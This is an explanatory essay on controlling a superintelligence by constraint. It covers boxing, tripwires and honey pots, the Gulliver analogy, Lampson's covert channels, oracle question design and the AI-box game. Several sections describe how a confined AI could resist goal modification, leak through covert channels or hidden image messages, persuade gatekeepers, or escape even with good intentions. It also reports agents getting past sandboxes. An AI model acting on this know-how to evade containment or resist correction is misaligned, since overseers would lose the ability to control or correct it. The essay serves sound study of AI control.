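# Can a superintelligence be controlled by constraint? Containment, capability gaps and the Gulliver analogy

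## What does controlling a superintelligence by constraint mean?

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, from scientific research to persuasion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its current meaning in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), and most of the vocabulary for discussing how to control such a system comes from the book's ninth chapter. Controlling a superintelligence by constraint means trying to keep it safe by limiting what it is able to do, for example by cutting its cables or requiring a human signature on its decisions. These limits would apply whether or not the system shared anyone's aims. Researchers disagree about whether this could work, partly because they mean different things by "control".

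A chess program that beats every human player does not meet the definition, because it can do nothing else. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, reserves the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that is autonomous, general and highly capable, at or above the level of top human experts. Superintelligence lies beyond that. Such systems, he writes, could run hundreds of times faster than people, take in far more data and form groups that work better than any group of humans. The definition does not specify the system's goals or the source of its advantage, so a mind no cleverer than a person's might qualify if it ran fast enough.

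No existing system is generally accepted as a superintelligence. When Aguirre wrote, he saw systems that were highly capable but narrow, general but in need of constant human oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. Systems have grown more capable since then, and in 2026 rogue AI agents from OpenAI carried out cyberattacks.

### What a system can do and what it wants

Bostrom approaches control through what economists call the principal-agent problem. Someone who hires an agent to find a house, for example, can't easily check how many houses the agent looked at, and the agent mostly wants the fee. Familiar remedies include paying a company's managers in shares. Bostrom finds two such problems in building a superintelligence. The project's sponsors have to get the engineers to do what the sponsors want, which is an ordinary principal-agent problem. The engineers then have to get the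 AI system to do what the engineers want, even after it has become more capable than they are. Bostrom calls this second problem the control problem.

He sorts the possible answers into two families. Capability control limits what the system can do. As John Danaher puts it in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the aim is that the system can't pose a threat "whatever its motivations might be". Motivation selection works on what the system wants, and the EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists the four versions that Bostrom describes:

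- direct specification, where the makers write down a goal or a set of rules (Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the best-known attempt)
- domesticity, where they give the system modest ambitions
- indirect normativity, where they give it a procedure for working out good values instead of the values themselves
- augmentation, where they start from an agent whose motives are already acceptable and make it smarter

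The more common term today for shaping a system's goals is alignment, which means making those goals agree with what its makers, or humanity, want. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates it by imagining people who are to ants roughly as a superintelligence would be to people, and who nevertheless spend their lives doing what ants would want. Those people would be aligned with the ants. A constraint is any limit on what a system can do that does not depend on what it wants, such as a barrier that would keep these people off the anthill even if they cared nothing for ants.

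Constraint promises safety without first having to solve alignment, because a barrier can work even if nobody knows the goals of the system behind it. A system with good goals would seem to need no barriers, but nobody can yet be sure of giving a very capable system good goals. Bostrom argues that intelligence does not supply them, since more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A wrong goal would matter less if people could notice and correct it, but the system might resist. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a system with almost any goal has a reason to protect that goal from change. It can predict that a modified version of itself would pursue a different outcome, and that less of the original outcome would then come about. They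 think that if developers trained a system resembling today's language models not to resist modification, and then made it smarter, the trained tendency would very likely not last. If that is right, an error in the goals might become hard to fix at about the time it became dangerous.

### Boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires

Bostrom divides capability control into four kinds. Danaher explains all four in a companion piece on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

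Boxing restricts the system's dealings with the outside world. Danaher observes that a typical AI system has an input channel, a processor and an output channel, and boxing narrows the channels while leaving the processor alone. The barrier can be physical, such as a closed room where the computer has no robot arm or network cable and sits inside a metal mesh (a Faraday cage). The mesh blocks radio signals, which a machine could in principle produce by moving electrons around in its own circuits. The barrier can also be informational, limiting what passes in and out. In the extreme case, the system receives typed questions and can reply only "yes" or "no". A confined system that may only answer questions is called an oracle, and *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) studies possible precautions for using one. The person who decides whether to release a boxed system,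 or to give it more access, is its gatekeeper.

Containment means keeping a system's effects inside a chosen boundary with physical or software barriers. Many writers also call it "confinement" or "boxing". The software version of the box is a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can run without touching anything outside it. OpenAI's agents got past barriers of this kind in July 2026.

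Incentive methods place the system in an environment where cooperating serves its goals. Bostrom's most detailed example uses cryptographic reward tokens, which are secret strings of numbers. The engineers create the tokens before the system, store them somewhere safe, and give the system the final goal of receiving them. They destroy the tokens if the system tries to seize them.

The arithmetic depends on how fast the value of the tokens falls. Suppose the most satisfaction the system can ever have is 1. The first token provides 0.99 of it, and each later token provides 99% of whatever remains, so all the later tokens together provide only 0.01. Suppose also that the system believes it has a 2% risk of losing the next token if it misbehaves and a 1% risk if it behaves well. Misbehaving then lowers its expected satisfaction from that token by 1% of 0.99, or 0.0099. In return, it could gain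 only a better chance at the remaining 0.01, most of which it would very probably get by behaving well, so it cooperates. Once it has the first token, the same calculation applies at a hundredth of the scale, so long-range schemes never become worth the risk.

Danaher finds it slightly confusing to class this as capability control, since it seems to overlap with motivation selection. He has a point, because the tokens influence only a system that wants them. By the definition of constraint above, incentives are a borderline case because the engineers control the system's circumstances, but its response depends on its goals.

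Stunting reduces the system's own abilities. Its makers might run it on slow hardware, give it little memory, or restrict its data, for example by letting it learn only about the chemistry of peptides (short chains of amino acids). Danaher notes that restricting data overlaps with informational boxing.

A tripwire is a detector that triggers a shutdown. Some tripwires monitor the system's behaviour. For example, a radio receiver beside the box can cut the power if it detects a transmission. Others regularly test the system's abilities and end the project if a skill appears suddenly or improves too quickly. Still others monitor its internal processing for suspicious changes, such as in how it represents its final values. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* adds that the tests should run without the system's knowledge, and that engineers could combine them with "honey pots", baits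 that tempt an ill-intentioned system into revealing itself. One example would be an unguarded network connection that leads nowhere.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for measures that prevent failures, "oversight" for measures that detect and remedy them, and "supervision" for both together. They worry that laws requiring "human oversight" without distinguishing it from control will entrench vague or inconsistent ideas. In their terms, a Faraday cage is a form of control and a tripwire is a form of oversight, though the tripwire helps only if someone can still stop the failure it detects. Bostrom insists that the methods be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be too late to impose any limit on it.

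### Physical and institutional constraint

Most of Bostrom's examples are pieces of equipment, but people constrain one another mainly by other means, which some writers expect to work on machines too. An institutional constraint is a limit that comes from law, contract, divided authority, markets or required human approval. For example, a bank might let an AI system prepare payments but require a human signature above a certain sum. According to *Superintelligence 13*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks it matters more that AI systems are governed by the same institutions that keep the peace among people than that they have the right values. He thinks people trust their neighbours because of those shared institutions, not because they are confident that their neighbours share their values.

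Institutional and physical limits often occur together. For example, the bank's software can enforce the approval rule by blocking large payments until someone enters a code. A rule that exists only in a policy document limits the system only as long as the system follows it or cares about the consequences of breaking it, so the rule is more like an incentive than a physical barrier.

Institutions can also constrain the people who build AI systems. States can require a company to obtain a licence before training a large model, agree by treaty to forbid such training, or make the company pay for the damage its systems cause. These measures affect the AI system only indirectly, through its developers. A liability law, for example, might lead a company to contain its system more securely or not to build it at all. This is Bostrom's sponsor-and-engineer problem on a larger scale, with the public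 as the principal and the developers as its agents.

The distinction between rules for builders and rules for the AI system is easy to miss in sentences that begin "we should control AI". A political scientist in the discussion under *Superintelligence 13* complained about this use of "we", because politics always includes a "them": rival states, competing agencies within one state, and less careful developers. Rules for builders are meant for all of these groups, while a rule for the AI system presupposes that some builder has already chosen to apply it.

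### What would count as success

The phrase "meaningful human control" is most closely associated with the debate over autonomous weapons, where, according to McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, in *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships*, there is general agreement that machines able to kill should not operate without human participation or oversight. Anthony Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, turned the phrase into a standard for superintelligence in his paper *Control Inversion*, which Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, described to readers of his newsletter that November. The standard has five parts:

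- Comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing and why.
- Goal modification: they can change what it is trying to achieve.
- Behavioural boundaries: they can set limits on its conduct, and the limits hold.
- Decision override: they can reverse a particular decision it has made.
- Emergency shutdown: they can turn it off.

Aguirre argues that people could not in practice have this level of control over a superintelligence. The list is a useful measure of what control would involve, whether or not he is right.

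Aguirre's standard is also much more demanding than containment. A superintelligence could be kept in a perfectly sealed room with no output channel and a power switch outside. Its behaviour would have a boundary and people could turn it off. But they might not know what it was thinking or be able to change its goals, and it would make no decisions that reached the world for them to override. It would be contained, but by Aguirre's standard its makers would not control it. They would also get nothing from it. If they let it show advice to a reader on a screen, that advice would begin to have effects outside the room. The missing properties would then matter, because a person who can't understand the advice can't judge whether to act on it.

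Some of the five properties can be achieved by either constraint or alignment, and shutdown is the clearest case. *Superintelligence 13* quotes Brian Clegg, a reviewer of Bostrom's book, who thought it gave too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by closing the power station that supplies the machine. That is a constraint, because it doesn't depend on the machine's goals. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) start instead from corrigibility, the property of a system that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They define a variant called shutdown instructability, and prove that a system with this property will shut down when appropriate, leave its users' autonomy intact and avoid harming them. Here shutdown works because of how the system is disposed to behave. Seeing a machine shut down on command is therefore not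 enough to tell whether it is controlled by constraint or by alignment.

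## What does Gulliver's captivity in Lilliput show?

Lemuel Gulliver, the ship's surgeon who narrates Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), wakes after a shipwreck to find that people under six inches tall have tied him to the ground. His reasons for remaining a captive are hard to separate. In the analogy, Gulliver represents a superintelligence and his tiny captors represent its overseers. The comparison seems to have no canonical source in writing on AI. *Artificial Stupidity* (2020) applies Swift's book to AI, but it uses a later voyage, in which Gulliver meets a professor with a mechanical engine that composes works of philosophy and poetry.

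The threads that people remember bind Gulliver only during the first two days of his stay in Lilliput, which lasts more than nine months. The events after the Lilliputians cut the threads matter more for the comparison.

### From the threads to the oath

Gulliver falls asleep on the grass about half a mile inland. During the night the Lilliputians fasten his arms, legs and hair to the ground with strings and pegs, and run more strings across his body. In the morning he can't get up, so he struggles until he breaks the strings on his left arm and wrenches out the pegs. He also loosens his hair enough to turn his head about two inches. The Lilliputians shoot more than a hundred arrows into his left hand, and when he struggles again they fire a larger volley. He decides to lie still until night, when he expects to free himself easily with the loose hand.

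The Lilliputians then feed him. About a hundred of them climb ladders to his mouth with baskets of meat, and afterwards they dance on his chest. Gulliver is tempted to "seize forty or fifty" of those within reach and throw them to their deaths. He holds back partly because he remembers the arrows and suspects that his captors could do worse. He also thinks that his submissive gestures amounted to a promise, and that he owes something to people who have fed him at such expense. When an official makes clear that he will remain a prisoner, Gulliver thinks again about breaking free, but gives in because of his blisters and the growing number of enemies.

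The Lilliputians have put a sleeping drug in Gulliver's wine. While he is unconscious, nine hundred men hoist him with pulleys onto a wheeled frame, and fifteen hundred horses pull it to the capital. There the Emperor's smiths lock ninety-one chains, each about the size of a lady's watch chain, to his left leg with thirty-six padlocks. The workmen cut the strings that bound him once they are sure he can't break loose. The chains are about two yards long, enough for him to walk in a semicircle and crawl into the disused temple where he sleeps.

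The Emperor's council considers starving Gulliver or shooting him with poisoned arrows, but worries that such a large corpse would cause a plague. Meanwhile, soldiers hand Gulliver six men who had shot at him for fun. He pretends to be about to eat one, then lets them all go unharmed. When officers report this to the council, the Emperor orders the nearby villages to supply Gulliver with food. Some weeks later, two officers search his pockets. The Emperor admits that they can't search him without his consent, and Gulliver lifts the men from pocket to pocket. He gives up his sword, pistols and gunpowder, but says nothing about a secret pocket that holds his spectacles and a small telescope.

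Gulliver swears to obey nine articles to regain his liberty. They forbid him to leave the country without a licence, enter the capital without an order or trample on anyone. They also require him to carry urgent messengers, help with building work and fight the rival island of Blefuscu. In return, his captors unlock his chains as soon as he swears and grant him enough food each day for 1,728 Lilliputians. The Emperor's mathematicians had found that he was twelve times their height and, because his body was the same shape as theirs, calculated that it had 12 × 12 × 12 times the volume.

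He tows away fifty of Blefuscu's warships, but refuses to help the Emperor turn the island into a province. He also puts out a fire in the Empress's apartment by urinating on it, which is a capital crime within the palace grounds. His enemies at court charge him with treason, and the council sentences him to be blinded and secretly plans to starve him afterwards. A courtier comes at night to warn him. Gulliver considers fighting, since "I might easily with stones pelt the metropolis to pieces", but he rejects the idea with horror when he remembers his oath, the favours he has received and his title of Nardac, the highest honour in the empire.

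Instead, Gulliver uses the permission the Emperor had already given him to visit Blefuscu, and leaves before anyone arrives to carry out the sentence. When Lilliput asks for him to be returned bound hand and foot, the ruler of Blefuscu answers that this is impossible. Gulliver eventually sails home in a boat he finds floating off the coast.

### Two arguments from one story

Someone who thinks constraint could work might take the morning on the grass as a model:

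1. No single string, peg or archer could have held Gulliver.
2. Together, they kept him on the ground.
3. A superintelligence would be like Gulliver in the relevant way, because its overseers could also surround it with many limits that were each too weak alone.
4. Therefore, overseers could hold a superintelligence even if no single barrier was a match for it.

The limits might be a sandbox, several tripwires and a rule that two people must approve any network access. A sceptic can use the same captivity to argue for the opposite conclusion:

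1. A constraint must limit a captive whatever he wants.
2. For most of his stay, Gulliver could have escaped or killed large numbers of his captors.
3. A sleeping drug stopped him for a few hours. Otherwise he held back out of fear, gratitude and respect for his own promise.
4. A superintelligence might have none of these motives, and its overseers might have nothing like the drug.
5. Therefore, what worked on Gulliver gives no assurance that constraint would work on a superintelligence.

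The first argument fits the opening scene fairly well. Gulliver can't get up, although he could snap any one of the strings. The strings and arrows also work better together than either would alone, as layered defences are supposed to, because the strings slow him down long enough for the archers to make struggling painful. But Gulliver doubts that the strings would have held for long. He praises the Emperor for not trying to kill him in his sleep, because the first pain might have roused him to enough rage and strength to break all the strings, and his captors could then have expected no mercy.

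The chains are better evidence for the first argument. Gulliver never breaks one, and he begs for his liberty every day on his knees, which suggests he can't simply walk off. On his first visit, the Emperor stays out of reach, which protects him whatever Gulliver feels. However, Gulliver never makes a determined attempt to break the chains. During his first weeks in them, he still has a sword as long as five Lilliputians, two pistols, a supply of gunpowder and a penknife, which he uses to cut the strings off the first of the six archers. He doesn't try any of these on the chains, so we don't know whether they would have worked. Even if they would not, the chains limited only where he could walk, and he could still have shot people beyond their two-yard length.

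Gulliver faces arrows twice, which allows a rough comparison. On the first day, he decides to lie still after a few volleys. When he steals the ships of Blefuscu, the enemy shoots several thousand arrows at him, and more than two hundred hit his face and hands while he cuts the anchor cables. He carries on despite great pain. It helps that he can now move freely and that the spectacles from the secret pocket protect his eyes. But much of the difference seems to come from what he wants, since he had little reason to endure the pain on the first day and was determined to take the ships at Blefuscu.

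Once Gulliver has sworn the oath, hardly anything physical restrains him. The city wall is two and a half feet high, and he steps over it. The capital can hold five hundred thousand people, whose combined bulk would equal that of about 290 Gullivers, yet he believes that the whole empire could hardly subdue him. He stays because he has promised to, because he likes his title of Nardac and because the Lilliputians feed him. The food allowance works much like Bostrom's reward tokens. When the council threatens to blind him, his reasons for leaving outweigh his reasons for staying and he goes, though his conscience still stops him from wrecking the city first.

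So the second argument fits more of the story, though it is overstated if it means that nothing ever physically held Gulliver. His captivity is weak evidence that constraint alone can control a giant, because for most of it his good behaviour came from his motives. It isn't good evidence that constraint must fail either, since the Lilliputians chose to remove his chains because they wanted a messenger, a builder and above all an ally. Reldresal, a minister friendly to Gulliver, tells him that he might not have been freed so soon if the empire had not been facing unrest at home and an invasion from Blefuscu.

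### How a superintelligence would differ from Gulliver

In some ways AI developers are better placed than the Lilliputians. Gulliver arrives in Lilliput as an adult, so his captors have had no say in his upbringing. They have only one giant, so they can't rehearse how he will react to something before they try it. They also can't inspect his mind. At the council, his enemy Admiral Bolgolam argues that "treason begins in the heart, before it appears in overt acts" and accuses Gulliver of being a traitor at heart, but he has no way to check. Developers choose what a system learns from. They can record its internal computations, even if they struggle to interpret them, and they can run the same system thousands of times to see what it does. How much these advantages help an overseer depends on how capable the system is.

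In other ways the Lilliputians had an easier task than an AI system's overseers would. Gulliver couldn't copy himself or outgrow the restraints the smiths had designed for him, whereas an AI system could be copied onto other machines, and its abilities could improve after its restraints were designed.

Size is also much easier to reason about than intelligence. The mathematicians needed only a quadrant (an instrument for measuring angles) and some arithmetic to work out how much Gulliver would eat. They could have estimated his strength too. Muscle strength depends roughly on cross-section, which grows with the square of height, so he would be nearer 144 times as strong as a Lilliputian than 1,728 times. Engineers have no such simple rule for working out how much stronger a barrier must be when the system behind it becomes twice as intelligent, or even for deciding what "twice as intelligent"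 means.

Gulliver also had a conscience that his captors could understand. He believed in hospitality and keeping promises before he learned their language. The Lilliputians did not have to instill these motives, whereas AI developers would have to solve alignment to give a system similar ones.

The most important difference from a superintelligence is that Gulliver is no cleverer than his captors. He describes the Lilliputians as excellent mathematicians and engineers. He also thinks at the same speed as they do, whereas the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks far faster than his jailers. At court, Gulliver doesn't notice the plot against him until a friend explains it, and he admits that he is a poor judge of such things. He is therefore far stronger than the Lilliputians but only about as intelligent, or perhaps slightly less so.

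People have long held animals stronger than themselves. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the remark that humans control tigers "not because we're stronger, but because we're smarter", and that giving up this position might mean giving up control as well. The Lilliputians are like zookeepers with a large and unusually cooperative animal, so we can learn little from their success about what would happen if the captive were also better at planning than they are.

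*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated April 1, restates familiar arguments against machines smarter than people as arguments against machines larger than people. One is that humans can already be any size, because they can stand on a chair or climb on each other's shoulders. Another is that a machine could never be larger than the same machine and a human together, which is true but wouldn't make the machine less dangerous. The paper uses size to expose weak reasoning about intelligence, which is a fair use of the comparison. Reasoning from Gulliver's strings to a superintelligence's restraints requires much more of it, because a gap in size would have to affect captivity in the same way as a gap in intelligence.

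### Children, mice and a laser pointer

Other prison stories make the captive smarter than the guards. The physicist Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote the paper on supersized machines, gives one in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). A disease has killed everyone over the age of five except you, and a group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and asked you to help humanity flourish. You want to help, but the children won't let you out to show them how to grow food, so you have to teach them to read and then give them written instructions. They also won't bring you tools, because they can't tell which ones you could use to escape. Tegmark expects you would try to break out even though you share the children's goal, because you could help them much more from outside.

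An adult is also bigger than a five-year-old, but the important difference here is in understanding. The children can't judge which requests are dangerous, so they must either refuse useful ones or accept some they don't understand. The story also makes Gulliver's good nature less reassuring. Goodwill kept him in Lilliput for months, but it is the reason Tegmark's prisoner wants to leave. A system with good intentions might therefore try to escape its constraints, just as a hostile one would.

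In *Our Final Invention* (2013), the documentary film-maker James Barrat imagines a prison guarded by mice. The prisoner can talk to the mice and might promise them cheese in exchange for freedom. Barrat doubts that the prisoner, once out, would feel much reverence for the mice, even on learning that they had created it. His scenario adds persuasion, which Gulliver hardly uses. Gulliver asks for his liberty and behaves well until he gets it, but he doesn't work out what each guard wants and offer it. Barrat also removes the gratitude that the Lilliputians relied on. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would feel gratitude, so its guards would be unwise to count on it.

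Both prisoners still escape by methods that a person can imagine. *AGI Analogies* (2018), an essay about the difficulty of picturing a much smarter opponent, questions whether such an opponent would do the same. It describes two cats that agree to sit still whatever happens. A person with a laser pointer can make them break the agreement in seconds, and the cats won't recognise the moving dot as an attack. A cat with the same goal might try tempting the other one, but it would never think of building a laser. On this view, people who imagine an AI system promising to cure cancer in exchange for its release are imagining what a clever human would do.

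The search of Gulliver's pockets shows that an inspection can fail even when the prisoner isn't trying to deceive anyone, if the inspectors don't know what the objects are for. The two officers are careful, and their inventory is accurate as far as it goes. They describe each pistol as a hollow pillar of iron with strange pieces sticking out, which "we know not what to make of", and they suspect that the watch is an animal or a god. They learn what a pistol does only because Gulliver fires one for the Emperor. They never see his spectacles, which later protect his eyes from arrows, the weapon that had kept him down on the first day. Gulliver hadn't mentioned the spectacles because he thought they were of no consequence to the Emperor, not because he had a plan for them.

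The essay's last example, about law, imagines an amoral person who argues so well that he can commit murder and talk the judge and jury out of punishing him every time. Gulliver, by contrast, considers standing trial but runs away, because he has read enough state trials to expect that the judges will decide as they please. Lilliput's courts could frighten him because he had no hope of talking his way out. The essay concludes that nobody can make a superintelligence subject to law, and that the problem to solve is alignment. This conclusion is too quick, because the example assumes a perfect arguer, and whether greater intelligence would bring unlimited powers of persuasion is part of what the two sides disagree about.

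### What an analogy can and cannot establish

A story can refute a claim that is too general. Some might claim that the weak can never hold the strong, but Gulliver wakes on the grass tied to the ground, which describes at least one way they might. The months after his oath are a good counterexample to the claim that a captive who behaves well must be under control. A story can also suggest what to check, such as whether anyone has tested a restraint against a captive who was really trying to break it, and whether the guards will want to remove it once they find the captive useful.

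Gulliver's captivity can't show how likely any of this is with a real system. Both arguments depend on a premise about how closely a superintelligence would resemble Gulliver, and Swift's book can't support that premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* has the same problem, though in it humanity is the confined mind and outwits captors who think much more slowly. A commenter on the EA Forum enjoyed the story but called it "a really bad analogy for AI risk", because the humans in it have a whole universe to compute and experiment with, while an AI system has only the resources that people give it. Conitzer likewise allows that his comparison with people and ants may not hold for some purposes.

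Fiction is also limited as evidence because the author decides what happens. Swift was writing satire, and his Lilliputian court resembled the one in London so closely that his first publisher, Benjamin Motte, disguised some of the harshest passages, according to the University of Virginia's edition of the book. Swift needed Gulliver to become a courtier, so he made the strings hold for a morning and later had the chains removed. Engineers can't decide how strong a real barrier is, but they can test it, at least against existing systems.

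## Can a sealed box hold a system that people still want to use?

Engineers were working on ways to confine untrustworthy programs decades before powerful AI systems existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center considered a customer who has to give private data to a program someone else wrote, such as a firm that runs its accounts through another company's tax program. The program must read the accounts to do its job but must not pass them to its owner or anyone else outside the firm. Lampson called this the confinement problem, and he wanted a solution that would confine any program, including one trying to evade it.

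### How a confined program can leak

Lampson found three kinds of route by which the data could get out:

- Storage channels are files and other records that the program can write and an outsider can read, then or later.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program's owner is supposed to see, such as the bill for the service.
- Covert channels are routes that nobody intended for communication but that carry information anyway, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

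Even a bill can leak information. Lampson estimated that a standard form of bill would reduce the leak to a few bits or a few tens of bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer), but that eliminating it would take much more.

A program that never calls another program can't leak. Lampson thought this rule quite impractical, because ordinary programs depend on the operating system to fetch data and share out the processor's time. His alternative was to trust the operating system, confine every other program that the confined one calls, and let the customer decide in advance what outsiders will see through the remaining channels. The operating system might have to slow the program down to enforce this. If the slowdown was too great, the customer could accept a small, limited leak. Steven Lipner, commenting in 1975, thought that closing the covert channels would slow computers down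 unreasonably.

Lampson was fairly optimistic, since he thought the number of channels was large but finite and that engineers could block them one by one. But he admitted that there was probably no rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system, and his own examples were only the ones he had thought of. An incomplete list may be good enough for a tax program, but it is less reassuring for a superintelligence, which might think of channels the engineers had missed.

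A superintelligence also raises a problem that Lampson set aside. His rules protect the customer from the program's owner, but they let the customer have the answer. He noted that a program could also hurt the customer by not doing what its owner advertised, and he saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program. The customer could at least use the wrong answers as evidence to claim compensation. But a superintelligence might use a wrong answer as an attack. Even if a box met Lampson's standard perfectly and no information reached anyone but the customer, the system could still influence the customer through its answers.

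### Why a useful box is never completely closed

A perfectly sealed box is safe but useless, and opening it even slightly has a price:

1. People can get what they want from a system, such as a medicine or a proof, only if some output leaves the box.
2. The output is useful only if somebody does something differently because of it.
3. The system's own processing determines the output, so the system affects what people do.
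4. Therefore, a box with useful output gives the system some influence over the world.

This seems right, but it shows only that the system has some influence on its user, as even a pocket calculator does. People who disagree about boxes mostly disagree about whether that influence can stay small while the output is still useful.

Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could put superhuman machines behind rules or physical barriers, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that a prisoner could, over some years of their own time, give the masters "helpful advice"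 that would incidentally lead to freedom.

At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. If they sleep for eight hours, the prisoner has more than nine hundred years to plan. But he also has to wait years for each reply, because the masters may need a little over five minutes, or ten of his years, to type a few sentences. He can spend centuries on each message and still has hardly any chance to try one, see how the masters react and try another. Escape would therefore depend on how much he could work out about them from very little evidence, and speed alone might not be enough for that. Vinge called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He expected stronger forms of superintelligence to differ from people in more than speed.

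Defenders of the box can also limit how long the system has to think. Its owners control its computation, so they could run it for long enough to answer one question, save the answer and restore the original copy. Lampson similarly required that a confined program keep no memory from one use to the next. Resetting the system stops it from building up knowledge of its guards over many conversations, but a fresh copy could still arrive at the same plan as the last one, since both start from the same state. If people later show the system its earlier answers, those can serve as its memory. The owners also need to limit computation rather than running time, because at Vinge's ratio a one-minute run would give the system almost two years to think.

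*The leakproof singularity* (2009) reports a talk in which the philosopher David Chalmers proposed creating AI systems inside simulated worlds, to keep them from learning about the people confining them. Nothing from our world would go in, and there would be no "red pills", after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that lets people leave a simulation. People could watch the systems, but the systems must not be able to tell how people reacted, or they might learn to manipulate people.

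By 2010, Chalmers had concluded that a truly leakproof box was impossible, or at least pointless, because anyone who observes the simulation receives information from it and is affected by it. A superintelligence that could talk to its makers might offer to cure diseases and end poverty in exchange for access to the world. If it understood human psychology well enough, it could work out what else would persuade them. Even without a conversation, a system that had read enough human writing could influence the people watching it through its behavior. If it had read none, the design of the simulated world would still contain hints about the designers. Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed.

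He still recommended simulated worlds for earlier and weaker systems, which he thought people could probably observe for a while without losing control. If the systems turned out well, their makers could relax the barriers in stages, beginning with limited communication. If not, the makers could leave them in isolation or slow the simulation down. He was reluctant to switch it off, because he thought this would be a form of genocide if the systems were conscious.

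Following his advice to keep information out limits what a system can do, more for some tasks than for others. A system with no information about people can still prove theorems, but it needs data on human biology to design a drug and a good deal of information about how people behave to advise a government.

Roman Yampolskiy's survey *On Controllability of AI* gathers pessimistic verdicts from many writers, and others have repeated the conclusion as if it were an experimental result. For example, *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) considers a message from an alien civilisation that contains an AI system, and cites current research as showing that even well-designed boxes are useless. The number of people who agree isn't strong evidence, because many of them rely on the same few sources. Apart from a theorem about undecidable questions, which is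 a different kind of argument, the case consists mainly of thought experiments like those of Vinge and Chalmers, and of a role-playing game from 2002.

### Asking an oracle for a drug

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a natural compromise, an oracle that only answers questions. Its owners can decide what to ask and how long an answer to accept. They thought that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system, but that even this narrow design posed considerable challenges.

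Suppose a company wants a drug that blocks a certain protein and has a confined superintelligence that it doesn't trust. Under the tightest restriction, the company's chemists list a thousand molecules, and the system answers only yes or no to whether each will block the protein. The company saves most of the cost of screening because it tests only the molecules that get a yes, and it never makes anything its own chemists didn't propose. The tests reveal any wrong yes, and although the company may never discover a wrong no, all it loses is an opportunity.

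The company mainly has to trust its own list. The oracle can still influence the result a little, because it chooses which ten of the thousand molecules to approve, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. If a molecule on the list had a harmful effect that nobody was going to test for, the oracle could pick it, but it couldn't add such a molecule to the list.

If the oracle can reply with a number, the company can also learn how strongly each molecule binds or what dose to try. A whole number from 0 to 999 carries about ten bits, compared with one for a yes or no. The chemists can use these numbers to rank their candidates and skip several rounds of trial and error. But a wrong number can be worse than a wrong yes, since a dose ten times too high might kill a volunteer. The company therefore has to trust either the oracle or its own safeguards, such as starting volunteers on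 a tiny dose and raising it slowly. It should also limit the number of digits, because a number with thousands of digits could carry a long message.

The widest answer is a complete recipe for a molecule that no chemist has thought of. A one-page recipe of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, is 24,000 bits. The company would gain most from a superintelligence with this kind of answer, because the narrower ones only help it with ideas its chemists already have. But it would have to trust that the molecule does only what the company wants, and that each step of the recipe is what it appears to be. Trials would catch many problems, but only those that someone thought to look for and that appeared before the trial ended. In the paper on alien messages, the cure for cancer is a set of blueprints for nanobots, and people would have to decide whether to build them without knowing how they worked.

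Defenders of oracles can propose limiting them to answers that people can check. A person can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, and a simple program can check a formal proof line by line. A drug recipe is harder to check than either, but easier than an economic policy whose effects take decades to appear. This limit would rule out some of an oracle's most valuable uses, but the remaining uses could still be very valuable.

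People also need to receive an answer safely before they can check it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), which Yampolskiy co-wrote, warns that an image from a very clever system could hide a message or exploit a flaw in the software that processes it. The paper recommends that people avoid two-way conversation with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence, and that above a higher level they take great care even with its log files.

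The danger of an answer depends on what people do with it as well as on how many bits it contains. If the company asked whether it was safe to connect the oracle to the internet and then acted on the reply, that single bit could matter more than the whole recipe. A question is usefully narrow if the company could survive acting on the worst possible answer.

### The AI-box game

Somebody has to keep these channels narrow, and the system might persuade that person to widen them. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a gatekeeper could simply keep refusing to release such a system. He believed that a mind much better than a human one could secure its release using only a text terminal. Nobody had such a mind to test, so he offered to play the AI himself.

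The rules that Yudkowsky published after the first two games work roughly like this:

- One player is the AI and the other is the gatekeeper, and they talk by private text chat for at least two hours.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Tricks don't count, and neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept plans for a device that a real system could use to escape.
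- The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, but may promise or threaten anything within the story.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may otherwise resist in any way, including by ignoring the arguments or dropping out of character.
- The AI player decides the result of any test within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can produce one, and it works.
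- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

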